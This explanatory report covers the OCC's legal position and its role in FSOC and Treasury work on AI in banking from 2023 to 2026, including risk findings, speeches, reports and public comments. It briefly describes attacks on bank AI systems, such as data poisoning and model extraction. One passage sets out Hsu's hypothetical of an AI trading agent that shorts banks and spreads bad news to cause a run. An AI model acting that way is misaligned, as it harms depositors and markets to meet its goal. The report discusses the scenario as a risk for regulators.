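# The OCC's part in Treasury and FSOC work on AI in financial services

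## The OCC's place in the Treasury and on the Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks in the United States. It was established in 1863 and is a bureau of the Treasury Department. Its head, the Comptroller of the Currency, is a voting member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council), a group of financial regulators that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council.

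Banks have long used statistical models to score borrowers, price loans and catch fraud. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) for the same jobs, and for newer ones such as answering customers and writing code. Since 2023 the Council and several Treasury offices have published findings, reports and recommendations on how AI could affect banks and the wider financial system. The OCC has a place in both bodies, so its name or its department's name is on much of this work, but how much of it the agency wrote, approved or had to carry out depends on its legal position.

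### What the OCC does, and how far it can bind a bank

The OCC describes itself as an "independent bureau" of the Treasury. It supervises national banks, federal savings associations (federally chartered savings institutions) and the federally licensed branches and agencies of foreign banks. Other regulators supervise state-chartered banks. As of September 30, 2025, the U.S. Treasury counted 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 foreign branches and agencies under OCC supervision, with about $16.7 trillion in assets. An undated OCC summary lists 994 institutions with $17.7 trillion, which the agency puts at 68 percent of all US commercial banking assets. In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC counted about 602 small entities among the institutions it supervises. An ordinary bank qualifies as small if it has assets of $850 million or less.

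OCC regulations are law, and the agency usually proposes them and takes public comment before publishing a final text. OCC guidance is advice on how to manage a particular risk. It does not have the force of law, as the OCC and the other banking agencies stated in their own regulations in 2021. Banks still tend to follow guidance closely because their examiners are familiar with it.

Most of the OCC's contact with banks happens in examinations. The OCC's *About Us* page describes on-site reviews by a nationwide staff, which numbers about 1,800. Examiners who find a serious enough weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that they expect management to take to the bank's board. The American Action Forum, a think tank, calls such findings "nonbinding but influential". The OCC's enforcement powers back them up. It can order a bank to cease and desist, or fine it, for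 breaking the law or for an "unsafe or unsound practice".

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, defined it by regulation. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition already, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The standard for a matter requiring attention is somewhat lower. Harm that examiners "could reasonably" expect is enough, and so is an actual violation of a banking law. If a concern doesn't meet that lower standard, an examiner can only make a "supervisory observation",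 which the bank is free to ignore.

If an examiner finds that a bank keeps thin records on an AI lending model and cannot explain why the model turns people down, the examiner now has to connect the weakness to material financial harm before demanding a fix, unless it breaks a banking law. In some of the 36 public comments on the proposal, critics argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that a focus on financial harm neglects operational risks and risks to consumers. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that the claim about early signs did not match their supervisory experience. Other commenters asked what counts as prudent when risks or activities are new. The agencies declined to draw up a list and left the matter to examiners' judgment, with higher expectations for institutions whose size, complexity or activities carry more risk.

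The regulation took effect on November 2, 2026, and applies only to supervision and enforcement from then on, so examiners worked without it for nearly all the period since 2023. Some courts had used a looser 1966 formula, under which the "possible consequences" of an imprudent practice could be enough to make it unsafe.

### The Secretary's direction and its limits

*Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, at the start of title 12 of the U.S. Code, has the Comptroller perform the duties of the office "under the general direction of the Secretary of the Treasury" but limits the Secretary's control. The Secretary "may not delay or prevent the issuance of any rule" by the Comptroller, and may not intervene in any matter or proceeding before the Comptroller, including enforcement actions, unless another law specifically provides for it. Congress added the ban on blocking rules in 1994 and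 spelled out the ban on intervening when it rewrote the section in 2010. The separation dates back further, as a 1950 reorganization transferred functions of other Treasury officers to the Secretary but not those of the Comptroller.

The protection covers rules and regulations, as well as matters and proceedings, which in ordinary usage means things like a charter application or a case against a bank. The text does not mention guidance, speeches, research or comments on another office's draft report. Read literally, it seems to leave all of these under the Secretary's general direction, and much of the federal work on AI in banking has taken these forms.

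The Secretary also has some influence through appointments. The President appoints the Comptroller to a five-year term with the Senate's consent, and must give the Senate reasons for removing a Comptroller early. But the Secretary appoints up to four Deputy Comptrollers and sets their pay, and a deputy serves as acting Comptroller when the post is vacant. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen designated Michael Hsu as First Deputy Comptroller in May 2021, and he led the agency as acting Comptroller until February 2025. Hsu therefore held the OCC's vote on the Council, without Senate confirmation, when the Council first treated AI as a vulnerability in 2023. Jonathan Gould became Comptroller on July 15, 2025.

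The OCC's independence is clearest in its funding. It receives no appropriations from Congress. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $1.159 billion, most of it from assessments, the fees it charges the banks it supervises. According to an OCC notice that appears as Compliance Alliance's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*, banks pay at the end of March and September. The OCC may consider a bank's activities, assets and condition when setting the fees.

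The bigger change since 2023 came from the White House. On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). The order is about "independent regulatory agencies" and does not name the OCC, but it uses a definition from title 44 of the U.S. Code that does, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. The law firm Clifford Chance also named the OCC in its briefing, *Executive Order Expands Presidential Power Over Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025).

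The order requires an agency to send its significant proposed and final rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publishing them. OIRA is part of the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agency heads must also coordinate their policies and priorities with OMB and two White House councils, and appoint a White House liaison. The opinions of the President and the Attorney General on questions of law bind every employee, in guidance as well as in rules. OMB may also adjust how agencies spend their appropriations, though that power has little effect on an agency that has no appropriations.

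None of this repeals the limits on the Secretary. The order includes a clause preserving any authority the law grants to an agency or its head, and the limits in title 12 name only the Secretary, not the President or OMB. The Treasury Secretary may not delay an OCC rule, but the rule must now pass review by an office that reports to the President. The OCC has complied. In April 2026 it sent OIRA an interim final rule on bank fees and an order overriding an Illinois law on card fees, according to Orrick's *OCC submits interim final rule, preemption determination to OMB* (2026). OIRA also classed the August 2026 rule on unsafe practices as significant, which made it subject to the same review. After February 2025, an OCC position on AI that matches White House policy may therefore reflect coordination as much as the agency's own judgment.

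### The Council and what its recommendations require

Congress created the Council in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) recounts that some observers thought regulators had missed the build-up to the crisis because each looked only at its own part of the system. Under the U.S. Code's *Council authority* section, the Council has three purposes: to identify risks to US financial stability, to respond to emerging threats to it, and to promote market discipline by ending any expectation that the government will rescue large financial companies from their losses.

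The U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* section sets out the membership. Ten members vote:

- the Treasury Secretary, who chairs
- the Comptroller of the Currency
- the heads of the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration
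- an independent member with insurance expertise

Five other members advise the Council but do not vote. They are the directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, both Treasury offices, and three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities. The Council meets at least once a quarter and makes most decisions by a majority of the voting members then serving. The Comptroller and the Secretary each have one of the ten votes.

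Each year the Council reports to Congress on its activities, market and regulatory developments, and possible threats to stability, and makes recommendations. Every voting member must submit a signed statement with the report, either affirming that the Council, the rest of the government and private firms are doing all they reasonably can to keep the system stable, or setting out what else is needed. A Comptroller who thought the country was neglecting a serious danger from AI could therefore say so formally in this statement. Signing the ordinary affirmation is weaker evidence of the Comptroller's views on AI, because it expresses a belief about financial stability in general, not agreement with each paragraph on AI.

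The OCC's obligations after a Council recommendation depend on which power the Council used. The Council may recommend "general supervisory priorities and principles" to its members and may include recommendations in its annual report. Congress did not require members to adopt these recommendations or respond to them. The Council's 2023 finding on AI appeared in an annual report.

The Council also has a more formal power, under section 5330 of title 12 (reproduced by FindLaw), to recommend that regulators apply new or stricter standards to a financial activity. It must first determine that the activity could create or increase the risk of serious problems spreading among financial companies or markets. It must also consult the regulators concerned and invite public comment, and the standards must take account of costs to long-term economic growth. The regulator must then either impose the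 standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days of the recommendation why it will not. The Council reports to Congress on what the regulator did.

The OCC can refuse even the strongest form of Council recommendation, provided it gives its reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)* report states that the Council "does not generally have direct regulatory authority". The main exception is that the Council can place a nonbank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, not the OCC. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's.

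### Three routes into federal AI work

The OCC's role in a federal document on AI therefore depends partly on who issued it. If the OCC wrote the document, alone or with other regulators, as it did the August 2026 rule with the FDIC, it is responsible for the content. If the Comptroller voted for the document as a member of the Council, the vote is evidence that the Comptroller agreed to it, but not of who drafted what. If the document came from another part of the Treasury, the OCC may have supplied material, commented on a draft or had no part at all, and readers cannot tell which from the department's name on the cover.

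The Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP) led the Treasury's March 2024 report on AI. It is easy to confuse with the OCC because both are part of the Treasury and have similar abbreviations, but OCCIP is a separate office and does not supervise banks.

Banks already had guidance relevant to AI in 2023. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. It advised banks to document their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and keep checking them in use. This guidance changed in 2026. In June 2023, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on third-party risk, the risk a bank takes on by relying on outside suppliers. It covers choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring the work and ending the arrangement,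 and the bank remains responsible for what it has contracted out. A bank that rents a language model from a technology company has reason to consult both documents, since it must judge a model that it did not build and usually cannot inspect. Neither document is a regulation, so a bank may decline to follow the advice as long as the result is not unsafe, unsound or illegal. Officials later relied partly on this nonbinding guidance when they wrote that existing rules already cover AI.

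## The Council names AI as a vulnerability, 2023 to 2024

On December 14, 2023, the Council named the use of AI in financial services as an "emerging vulnerability" for the first time. In the Council's reports, a vulnerability is a feature of the financial system that could make a shock do more damage. Naming one is a finding and does not create a rule. FSOC's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) covers 14 vulnerabilities, including commercial real estate, cybersecurity and the weaknesses that bank failures had exposed that spring. Its section on AI is less than three pages long.

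The OCC had called AI an emerging risk a week earlier in its own *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2023* (2023), a regular survey of risks to the banks it supervises. The agency found that banks had adopted AI cautiously. It warned that AI systems can repeat past discrimination if they learn from data that reflects it. It advised banks to treat AI like any other new product, with due diligence and a controlled process for making changes.

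### The risks the Council described

The Council defined AI loosely, as machines doing tasks once thought to require human intelligence. It said that AI is not always clearly different from older statistical methods, and that some regression techniques (ways of fitting an equation to past data) that firms have used for decades could arguably count as AI. This broad definition makes it hard to tell how fast AI use is growing or which models the finding covers.

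The Council listed fraud detection, customer service, document review and decisions on consumer credit as current uses of AI. Some institutions used it extensively and others sparingly, and use could vary between departments of the same firm. The Council gave no figures for any of this.

Several of the risks come from opacity. Some AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into an output. A bank using one struggles to judge whether the model is conceptually sound, and so when to rely on it. Opacity can also hide bias. If a lending model rejects too many applicants from one group and nobody can tell which facts drove the refusals, the bank may be breaking fair lending law without knowing it. The Council noted that each technique for explaining models has weaknesses. It held the institutions using AI responsible for dealing with the problem, with regulators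 helping to ensure that they do.

Data matters more in AI than in traditional modeling, where a person usually chooses the variables before analyzing the data. An AI model's form depends more on the data, so poor data can distort the model itself. The data may also come from less structured sources, such as a collection of documents. The Council therefore called for controls on data quality, security, privacy and timeliness. Firms that build their own models should also check where the training data came from and whether they have legal permission to use it.

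A model can also be overfit, meaning it follows its training data too closely and works poorly in new conditions. For example, a credit model trained on data from years of low unemployment could misjudge borrowers in a recession.

Generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content from patterns in large datasets, brings further problems. It can make convincing errors that only an expert notices. It may answer the same question differently on different days. Users may not know which sources it drew on, and a bank may have too little control over the underlying data to govern it properly.

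### Recommendations without new requirements

The Council recommended "monitoring the rapid developments in AI, including generative AI", so that oversight keeps up with or stays ahead of emerging risks while still allowing efficiency and innovation. To support this, it recommended that financial institutions, market participants and regulators build more expertise and capacity to monitor AI and identify risks. It noted that existing requirements and guidance "may apply to AI", including general risk management requirements and fair lending rules, although earlier in the section it said more firmly that existing requirements "also apply". The Council also supported a G7 expert group's international work on cybersecurity and emerging technologies.

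No new rule, data collection or deadline followed from these recommendations, and the Council did not use its formal power to recommend stricter standards on AI. It asked for more on other subjects in the same report, telling members to develop proposals for collecting missing data on short-term funding markets. It also asked Congress to close gaps in crypto-asset regulation and to give the regulators of credit unions and housing finance power to examine their institutions' outside suppliers.

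### A risk to firms or to the system

The Council defines financial stability as the financial system's ability to withstand events that could stop it from supporting the economy through functions such as making payments and allocating resources. An opaque or overfit model harms the firm that uses it and the firm's customers, but it would threaten the whole system only if many firms had such problems at once or one firm's trouble spread to others. The 2023 section on AI does not explain how either would happen, so it shows little risk to financial stability as the Council defines it.

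At the meeting that approved the report, Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that it covered "micro challenges" such as explainability, accuracy and bias, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023). He also saw "macro challenges" if one or a few AI models came to dominate the market, because many firms relying on the same model could make the same decision. National Mortgage News' *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* quotes him as adding that "they may not even know it". The outlet also attributed a warning about herd behavior to the report, but the report's AI section contains no such warning.

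Gensler argued, in part, that model risk guidance like that of 2011 needed updating and that even an updated version would be insufficient, because such guidance mainly addresses individual firms. If five banks rented the same lending model, each could test it properly and find it accurate without learning that all five would cut off the same borrowers in the same week. Gensler wanted Council members to consider policies for the whole financial system. He supported this with an analogy to internet search and cloud computing, where a few companies dominate. The danger was plausible, but nobody had measured it in 2023, and the minutes record no data from him on which AI models banks were using.

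### The OCC's vote and Chopra's objection

The Council, including Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu, approved the report unanimously. According to the resolution, the staffs of the members and their agencies prepared the report, and the members reviewed and commented on it. OCC staff therefore helped prepare the report, but the minutes do not show who drafted the section on AI.

Hsu mentioned AI once in his statement, which the OCC (2023) published the same day. He listed it with third-party arrangements as an emerging risk, supported the report's recommendations and said he looked forward to working on them. He and the other nine voting members also told Congress in a formal statement that "additional actions" were needed and that the report's recommendations "should be fully addressed". This committed him to more than a routine assurance that the system was well managed, but the joint statement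 does not mention AI, and the members used the same wording again in 2024.

Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), also voted for the report but was less satisfied with it. He told the meeting in *Prepared Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that "it is not enough to draft reports, we must also act." He was speaking of large technology firms that were moving into payments, running cloud services for banks and supplying the models behind new uses of AI. He argued that regulators had left legal powers unused in the years before the 2023 bank failures. He pointed out that the Council had no nonbank firms under the stricter supervision it can impose.

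Chopra had raised the same concern with senators shortly before. Law360's *CFPB's Chopra Warns AI Could Spark Flash Crash, Bank Runs* reports that he was wary of the Council becoming a "book report club". He thought generative AI deserved a closer look to see whether the Council needed to use any of its tools, but he did not specifically call for placing AI companies under supervision. The Council's power to do so covers nonbank financial companies, and a developer that sells language models to every industry would probably not qualify as one.

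In June 2024, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued for starting with monitoring. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, she said that regulators were "not starting from scratch", because they already had guidance on model risk and third-party risk. She acknowledged that AI also raised new issues and was changing quickly. She suggested scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms work through possible futures to find weaknesses before they cause harm.

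The Council knew so little in December 2023 that it had good reason to hold off on new standards. A formal recommendation requires the Council to identify a particular activity that could spread serious problems through the financial system, and its report had not done so. Chopra's objection is stronger when applied to the monitoring. Regulators cannot tell whether banks depend on the same few models unless someone collects that information, and the Council had not asked anyone to collect it.

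### The June 2024 conference and Hsu's speech

The Council and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, held a conference on AI and financial stability on June 6 and 7, 2024. Lee says in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* that it was the Council's first such conference in almost a decade. The Brookings Institution's *AI and financial stability* describes the conference as a step toward carrying out the 2023 recommendation to build expertise.

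Some participants wanted more than a reminder that existing rules apply. Terah Lyons, head of AI policy at JPMorgan Chase, thought regulators should give clearer guidance on how to use AI responsibly. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance wanted trusted institutions to test models thoroughly before release. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argued that some uses may be so risky that rules should forbid them. She also repeated Gensler's concern that firms using the same data and algorithms would act "in lockstep".

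Hsu spoke by livestream, and the OCC released longer written remarks. *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024) separates the risks of AI that firms use as a tool from those of AI that criminals or hostile states use as a weapon.

Hsu expected the main danger of AI as a tool to be that firms would adopt it faster than they built controls. Between 2002 and 2005, trading in some derivatives grew so fast that large banks and dealers built up a backlog of trades they had not formally confirmed. They did not fix this partly because they feared losing business. Hsu thought it was very hard to recognize when growth was outpacing controls, so banks should decide in advance where to pause.

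Hsu proposed "gates" between three stages of AI use. AI first provides information for a person's decision, then works as a "co-pilot" that helps the person act, and finally becomes an "agent" that acts by itself. Before moving to the next stage, a bank should have suitable controls and know who is accountable. Hsu took the stages from the history of electronic trading. Computers that trade automatically have made sudden market crashes more likely, and they need much stronger controls than screens that only display prices.

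Hsu was concerned about the use of AI as a weapon for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly pushed down the stock market. He also imagined an AI agent instructed to maximize stock returns. It learns that bank runs come before crashes, bets against several banks and then spreads bad news about them to start a run. This hypothetical scenario describes how one AI system could affect the wider financial system, which the 2023 report had not done. The scenario was easier to believe after March 2023, when depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank withdrew more than 20 percent of their deposits in a day. Regulators thought that social media had contributed to the speed of the withdrawals.

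Most of Hsu's proposals concerned accountability. He described the case of Jake Moffatt, who bought an Air Canada ticket after the airline's chatbot wrongly advised that he could claim a bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, but a Canadian tribunal ruled against it. Hsu found the result intuitive, but pointed out that the company running the underlying language model was far better able to fix the chatbot than Air Canada was. In his view, accountability works best when the people responsible for an outcome are those most able to change it.

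Hsu suggested a "shared responsibility" model like the one in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer are each responsible for particular parts of the service. For AI, the parts would be the computing infrastructure, the model and the application built on it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body with a consortium of more than 280 organizations, could work out the details. He doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone could enforce this. The alternatives he mentioned included industry self-regulation and the British practice of splitting the cost of refunding victims of some payment fraud. He thought the Council could help by coordinating agencies, organizing research and making recommendations to Congress.

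The shared responsibility Hsu discussed differs in emphasis from the 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which leaves responsibility with the bank. Sharing it would give AI developers more reason to fix faulty models, but could also give banks less reason to reject models they do not understand. Air Canada, for example, had chosen to offer the chatbot to its customers. Hsu did not settle how to divide the liability, and his speech did not change the guidance.

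### What the 2024 report added

The Council unanimously approved its next annual report on December 6, 2024, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024). FSOC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) keeps the earlier concerns about explainability, data, performance and bias. It replaces the loose definition of AI with one from federal law, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The Council also reported that its AI Working Group had spent the year identifying risks and assessing their possible effects.

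The largest addition is an account of how AI could threaten the system as a whole:

- **Herding:** Firms that use the same vendor, similar data or the same assumptions may reach the same judgments about borrowers or take the same trading positions. In a crisis this could make prices swing further and cash harder to raise.
- **Hidden connections:** Complex and opaque systems make it difficult to find weaknesses, or to see that different firms' systems are linked.
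- **Shared data:** An attacker who corrupts a dataset, or someone who makes an honest mistake in it, could affect many firms at once.
- **Concentrated vendors:** One supplier's error could spread through the system, and firms may have no easy substitute if the supplier fails. Small banks and credit unions are especially exposed because they often lack the staff to examine what they buy.

The Council also wrote more about how criminals can use AI. It makes familiar attacks easier for people with little skill, and fraudsters can use fake audio or video to get past a bank's identity checks. Realistic false information generated with AI could also move markets.

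The Council's published analysis now included Gensler's "macro challenges." Its AI section does not include the gates or the model of shared responsibility that Hsu had proposed. He still supported the report and its recommendations in a statement published by the OCC, mentioning AI in a list with digital assets and climate risk.

The 2024 recommendations focus more on the regulators. The Council asked its member agencies to keep monitoring AI so that "policies are updated to address emerging risks", and supported joint work to build expertise on systemic risk. The recommendations no longer include the reminder about existing rules. The Council still did not propose a specific rule or set a deadline. It acknowledged that concentration among AI vendors can be hard to detect, but again did not ask its members to collect data on which vendors banks use.

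## Treasury's two reports and request for information, 2024

The Comptroller had a vote on the Council's findings but none on the AI reports Treasury issued in the same period. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked in January 2025, gave the Treasury Secretary 150 days to publish a report on "best practices for financial institutions to manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks". Treasury released it on March 27, 2024, a day before the deadline. That June, Treasury asked for public comment on AI in finance more broadly, and in December it published a second report, on the comments it received.

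Treasury offices other than the OCC wrote both reports. OCCIP, the department's cybersecurity office, led the first, according to U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024). The Office of Financial Institutions, part of the main department, led the second.

### Forty-two interviews

U.S. Treasury staff held 42 interviews in late 2023 for *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). The annex lists 42 outside participants and does not include the OCC. Most are large banks, technology companies, consultancies and trade groups. Only five are community banks or credit unions. The two government bodies listed are the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, and the National Institute of Standards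 and Technology (NIST).

Treasury cautioned that the findings reflected participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how much AI the industry used. Interviews are useful for learning how firms use AI and what worries them about it, but these cannot establish how common a practice is because the participants were not a random sample. Participants also did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, which makes their accounts hard to compare.

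### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

Criminals can use AI to write more convincing messages, vary malicious software so that filters miss it, and find software flaws before banks repair them. Most interviewees from financial institutions thought the successful attacks so far had mainly involved deceiving people and faking identities. Treasury described an early case in which fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British subsidiary to transfer nearly $250,000. In 2024, fraudsters posing as a chief financial officer reportedly tricked an employee in Hong Kong into sending $25 million. Treasury concluded that even a live video call with a known client might no longer be enough to verify identity.

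AI may also help criminals create "synthetic identities", fake people assembled from the personal details of several real ones. The criminals use the identity normally until it has a credit record, then take out a large loan and disappear. In a 2023 survey commissioned by the company Deduce, 87 percent of the companies questioned had given credit to such customers. The researchers could not show that AI had caused the recent increase.

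A bank's own AI systems can also be targets. Attackers may corrupt the data a model learns from, or design an input that makes it give the answer they want. They may also query the model repeatedly to extract confidential data or build a working copy of it. AI is more exposed than ordinary software to attacks on data, because the data shapes how the system behaves. Banks therefore need to protect training and test data, which they may previously have regarded as low risk.

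Many of the practices Treasury recommended came from the institutions it interviewed. These institutions were fitting AI into their existing risk management, in which the business unit using a system has primary responsibility for it, a separate risk team oversees that unit, and auditors check the controls. Treasury advised banks to ask suppliers which AI models their products contain, what happens to the bank's data, and whether they will notify the bank of changes. It also suggested replacing login codes sent by text message with stronger methods, such as physical security keys. Generative AI may not be suitable for decisions that need a clear explanation.

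### Why small banks fall behind on fraud

A fraud-detection model typically learns from past transactions, including ones that turned out to be fraudulent. Fraud is rare, so smaller banks have far fewer examples of it. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a bank that has processed 100 million payments has 10,000 cases to learn from, while a bank that has processed one million has 100. The smaller bank has probably also seen fewer kinds of fraud.

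One large firm told the U.S. Treasury that models trained entirely on its own records had cut fraud by an estimated 50 percent. Another interviewee reported having about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention. Smaller institutions said they had too little data to build such models, even if they could overcome their other shortages. They relied on suppliers, including "core providers", the companies that run a bank's basic account and payment systems. Some of these institutions had trouble getting their own data from core providers.

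Treasury expected fraudsters to turn to smaller banks when large banks blocked them. Several interviewees thought the gap could eventually push customers and business toward large institutions. Both predictions are plausible, but Treasury gave no figures comparing fraud losses at large and small banks, and the 50 percent reduction was the firm's own estimate.

Sharing fraud data would give small banks more cases to learn from. Financial firms have exchanged information about cyberattacks through an industry center since 1999, but they had no similar center for fraud. The American Bankers Association (ABA) was developing an exchange, and Treasury suggested that the government could contribute its historical fraud reports to a shared pool. The pool would need strong privacy protections because transaction records reveal a lot about people's lives. It could also reproduce bias if past fraud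 cases overrepresent some groups.

Treasury planned to lead talks between the industry and the core providers, and to include the agencies that oversee those providers. It gave the OCC no specific task on this issue.

### The other proposals of March 2024

Treasury wanted a common vocabulary for AI and included a glossary as a first attempt. Some firms complained that vendors' descriptions of their products did not match how the products worked. Treasury also thought that "hallucination", the usual term for a false output from generative AI, could mislead users by wrongly implying that the system meant something by the output.

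It also proposed adapting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, to the financial sector. Another idea was a "nutrition label" for AI products, which would list in a standard format the data used to train a model, where the data came from and what the supplier does with information that customers enter.

Most of the interviewed firms had difficulty explaining the outputs of advanced models. Treasury proposed more research on explainability and better methods for testing and auditing models that nobody can fully explain. Its remaining proposals covered staff training, digital identity, and coordination among regulators at home and abroad.

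### Where the OCC comes into the March report

Treasury cited the OCC mainly in footnotes to a summary of existing rules. The footnotes cite the OCC's standards for safety and soundness and for information security, its stricter standards for large banks, its rule on reporting computer incidents, and a 2017 bulletin on new products. They also cite the guidance on model risk and third-party risk. In the summary, Treasury made the same point as the Council did in 2023, that existing expectations apply to AI even where they do not mention it. Treasury expressly took no position on whether the rules had gaps.

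An industry paper in the annex describes discussions that the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), which represents major financial firms and trade associations, held with its members in fall 2023. Most institutions said that they based their model controls on the OCC's model risk guidance, although the paper does not give the number of institutions that took part. This suggests that the OCC influenced how banks managed AI through guidance dating from 2011.

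The OCC's contribution to the report itself is less clear. Treasury listed regulatory agencies among the "additional stakeholders" in its research. Members of the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), a group of federal and state regulators that includes the OCC, also suggested two topics for the summary of rules. The OCC may have commented through this committee, but neither document records any specific contribution by the OCC.

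All the participants agreed that the existing rules allowed "prudent innovation". Firms have reason to avoid criticizing their regulators to a government department, so this agreement is weak evidence that the rules worked well. Several stakeholders said that smaller institutions might benefit from more detailed guidance, while larger ones generally preferred flexibility. Some firms feared that state and federal regulators would adopt conflicting requirements.

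### The June 2024 request for information

Treasury released its request for information on June 6, 2024, the day the Council's AI conference opened. The OCC and four other agencies had issued a similar request three years earlier, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Department Issues Request for Information on the Use of AI* (2024). U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names the department's central "Departmental Offices" as the issuing agency, not the OCC.

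Treasury's request for information had 19 questions, on subjects including the types of models in use, barriers to entry, opportunities and risks, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests information on AI in financial services sector* (2024). Treasury also asked about obstacles to responsible use and AI's effects on consumers and investors, according to BankersOnline's *Comments due on Treasury RFI on use, opportunities, and risks of AI*.

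Treasury received 103 comment letters by the August 12 deadline, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024). They came from financial firms, consumer advocates, technology providers, financial technology companies, trade associations and consultants, among others. The CFPB also sent a letter, but the report mentions none from the OCC.

Liang Jensen and Casey Laxton, senior policy advisors at Treasury, led the writing of this December 2024 report. Staff from eight other parts of the department, including OCCIP but not the OCC, worked with their office.

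Comment letters can reveal problems that officials had not considered, but the people who write them usually have a stake in the outcome. Jensen and Laxton generally attribute views to "some" or "many" respondents without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how many held each view. The letters also cannot show how often AI lending models discriminate or how many banks depend on the same supplier.

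### What the letters said about AI in finance

Respondents reported that financial firms used AI in almost every part of their business, including lending, trading, customer service and compliance. Most of this was older machine learning. Firms were using generative AI more cautiously, often for internal work such as writing code and searching documents. Respondents also cited an IBM survey of 600 bank executives worldwide, in which about 78 percent of institutions were introducing generative AI for at least one purpose and 8 percent were introducing it across the whole enterprise. The 78 percent could include small trials, so it does not show that banks depended on generative AI.

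Respondents hoped that lenders could use AI to assess people without a credit history by analyzing their rent payments or utility bills. They also mentioned translation for customers and tools that screen mortgage decisions for discrimination. One respondent warned that nonfinancial data might not predict whether someone will repay a loan.

Jensen and Laxton describe what the respondents disagreed about but rarely say who took which side, so their summary cannot be used to clearly separate the positions of industry and consumer groups.

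Respondents disagreed about the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. Under the act, with some exceptions, a firm may share a customer's private information with an unaffiliated company if it gives notice and the customer does not object. Several respondents wanted firms to get consent first. Others thought the current law was sufficient and feared that stricter rules would make models harder to develop, particularly if firms had to remove a person's data from a model they had already trained.

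Respondents broadly accepted that bias was a risk but proposed different remedies. Some supported searching for "less discriminatory alternatives", models that do the same job with smaller disparities between groups, and asked regulators which measures to use. Testing for bias is difficult because not all firms collect demographic data on prospective borrowers.

Some respondents wanted regulators to ban unexplained AI outputs from decisions that affect consumers. Others warned that forcing suppliers to reveal too much about their models could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Proposals for chatbots ranged from telling customers they are dealing with AI to requiring a regulator's approval before launch. One respondent said that banks had wrongly closed accounts because of imprecise AI models for detecting suspicious activity, and that customers had no way to appeal.

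The comments on suppliers bear most directly on the OCC. Respondents generally agreed that the 2023 third-party guidance from the OCC and the other banking agencies covered many of the risks. Some wanted it updated to address dependence on a few suppliers, suppliers' own suppliers, and when a bank may hire someone else to do its checks. Others doubted that a small bank could manage these risks at all, since it has little power to change a large AI company's contract. They urged regulators to consider using the Bank Service Company Act, which already lets the federal banking agencies examine certain suppliers. Another suggestion was to certify AI products, but one respondent objected that a licensing requirement could further reduce the number of suppliers.

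### The December recommendations

Jensen and Laxton set out five next steps:

| Recommended step | Who should act |
|---|---|
| Keep working toward consistent AI standards at home and abroad, including product labels | Governments, regulators and the financial sector |
| Study gaps in the rules, including uneven supervision of banks and nonbanks and possible harm to consumers | Government agencies, regulators and financial firms |
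| Look for improvements to risk management frameworks and clarify what supervisors expect | Financial regulators |
| Share more information, help smaller firms develop AI and consider monitoring dependence on a few AI suppliers | Government agencies and the financial sector |
| Check AI uses against existing law before deployment and again as needed | Financial firms |

Treasury also repeated the Council's request that Congress give regulators adequate power over outside suppliers. The OCC already had some of this power, so the gap was mainly at other agencies.

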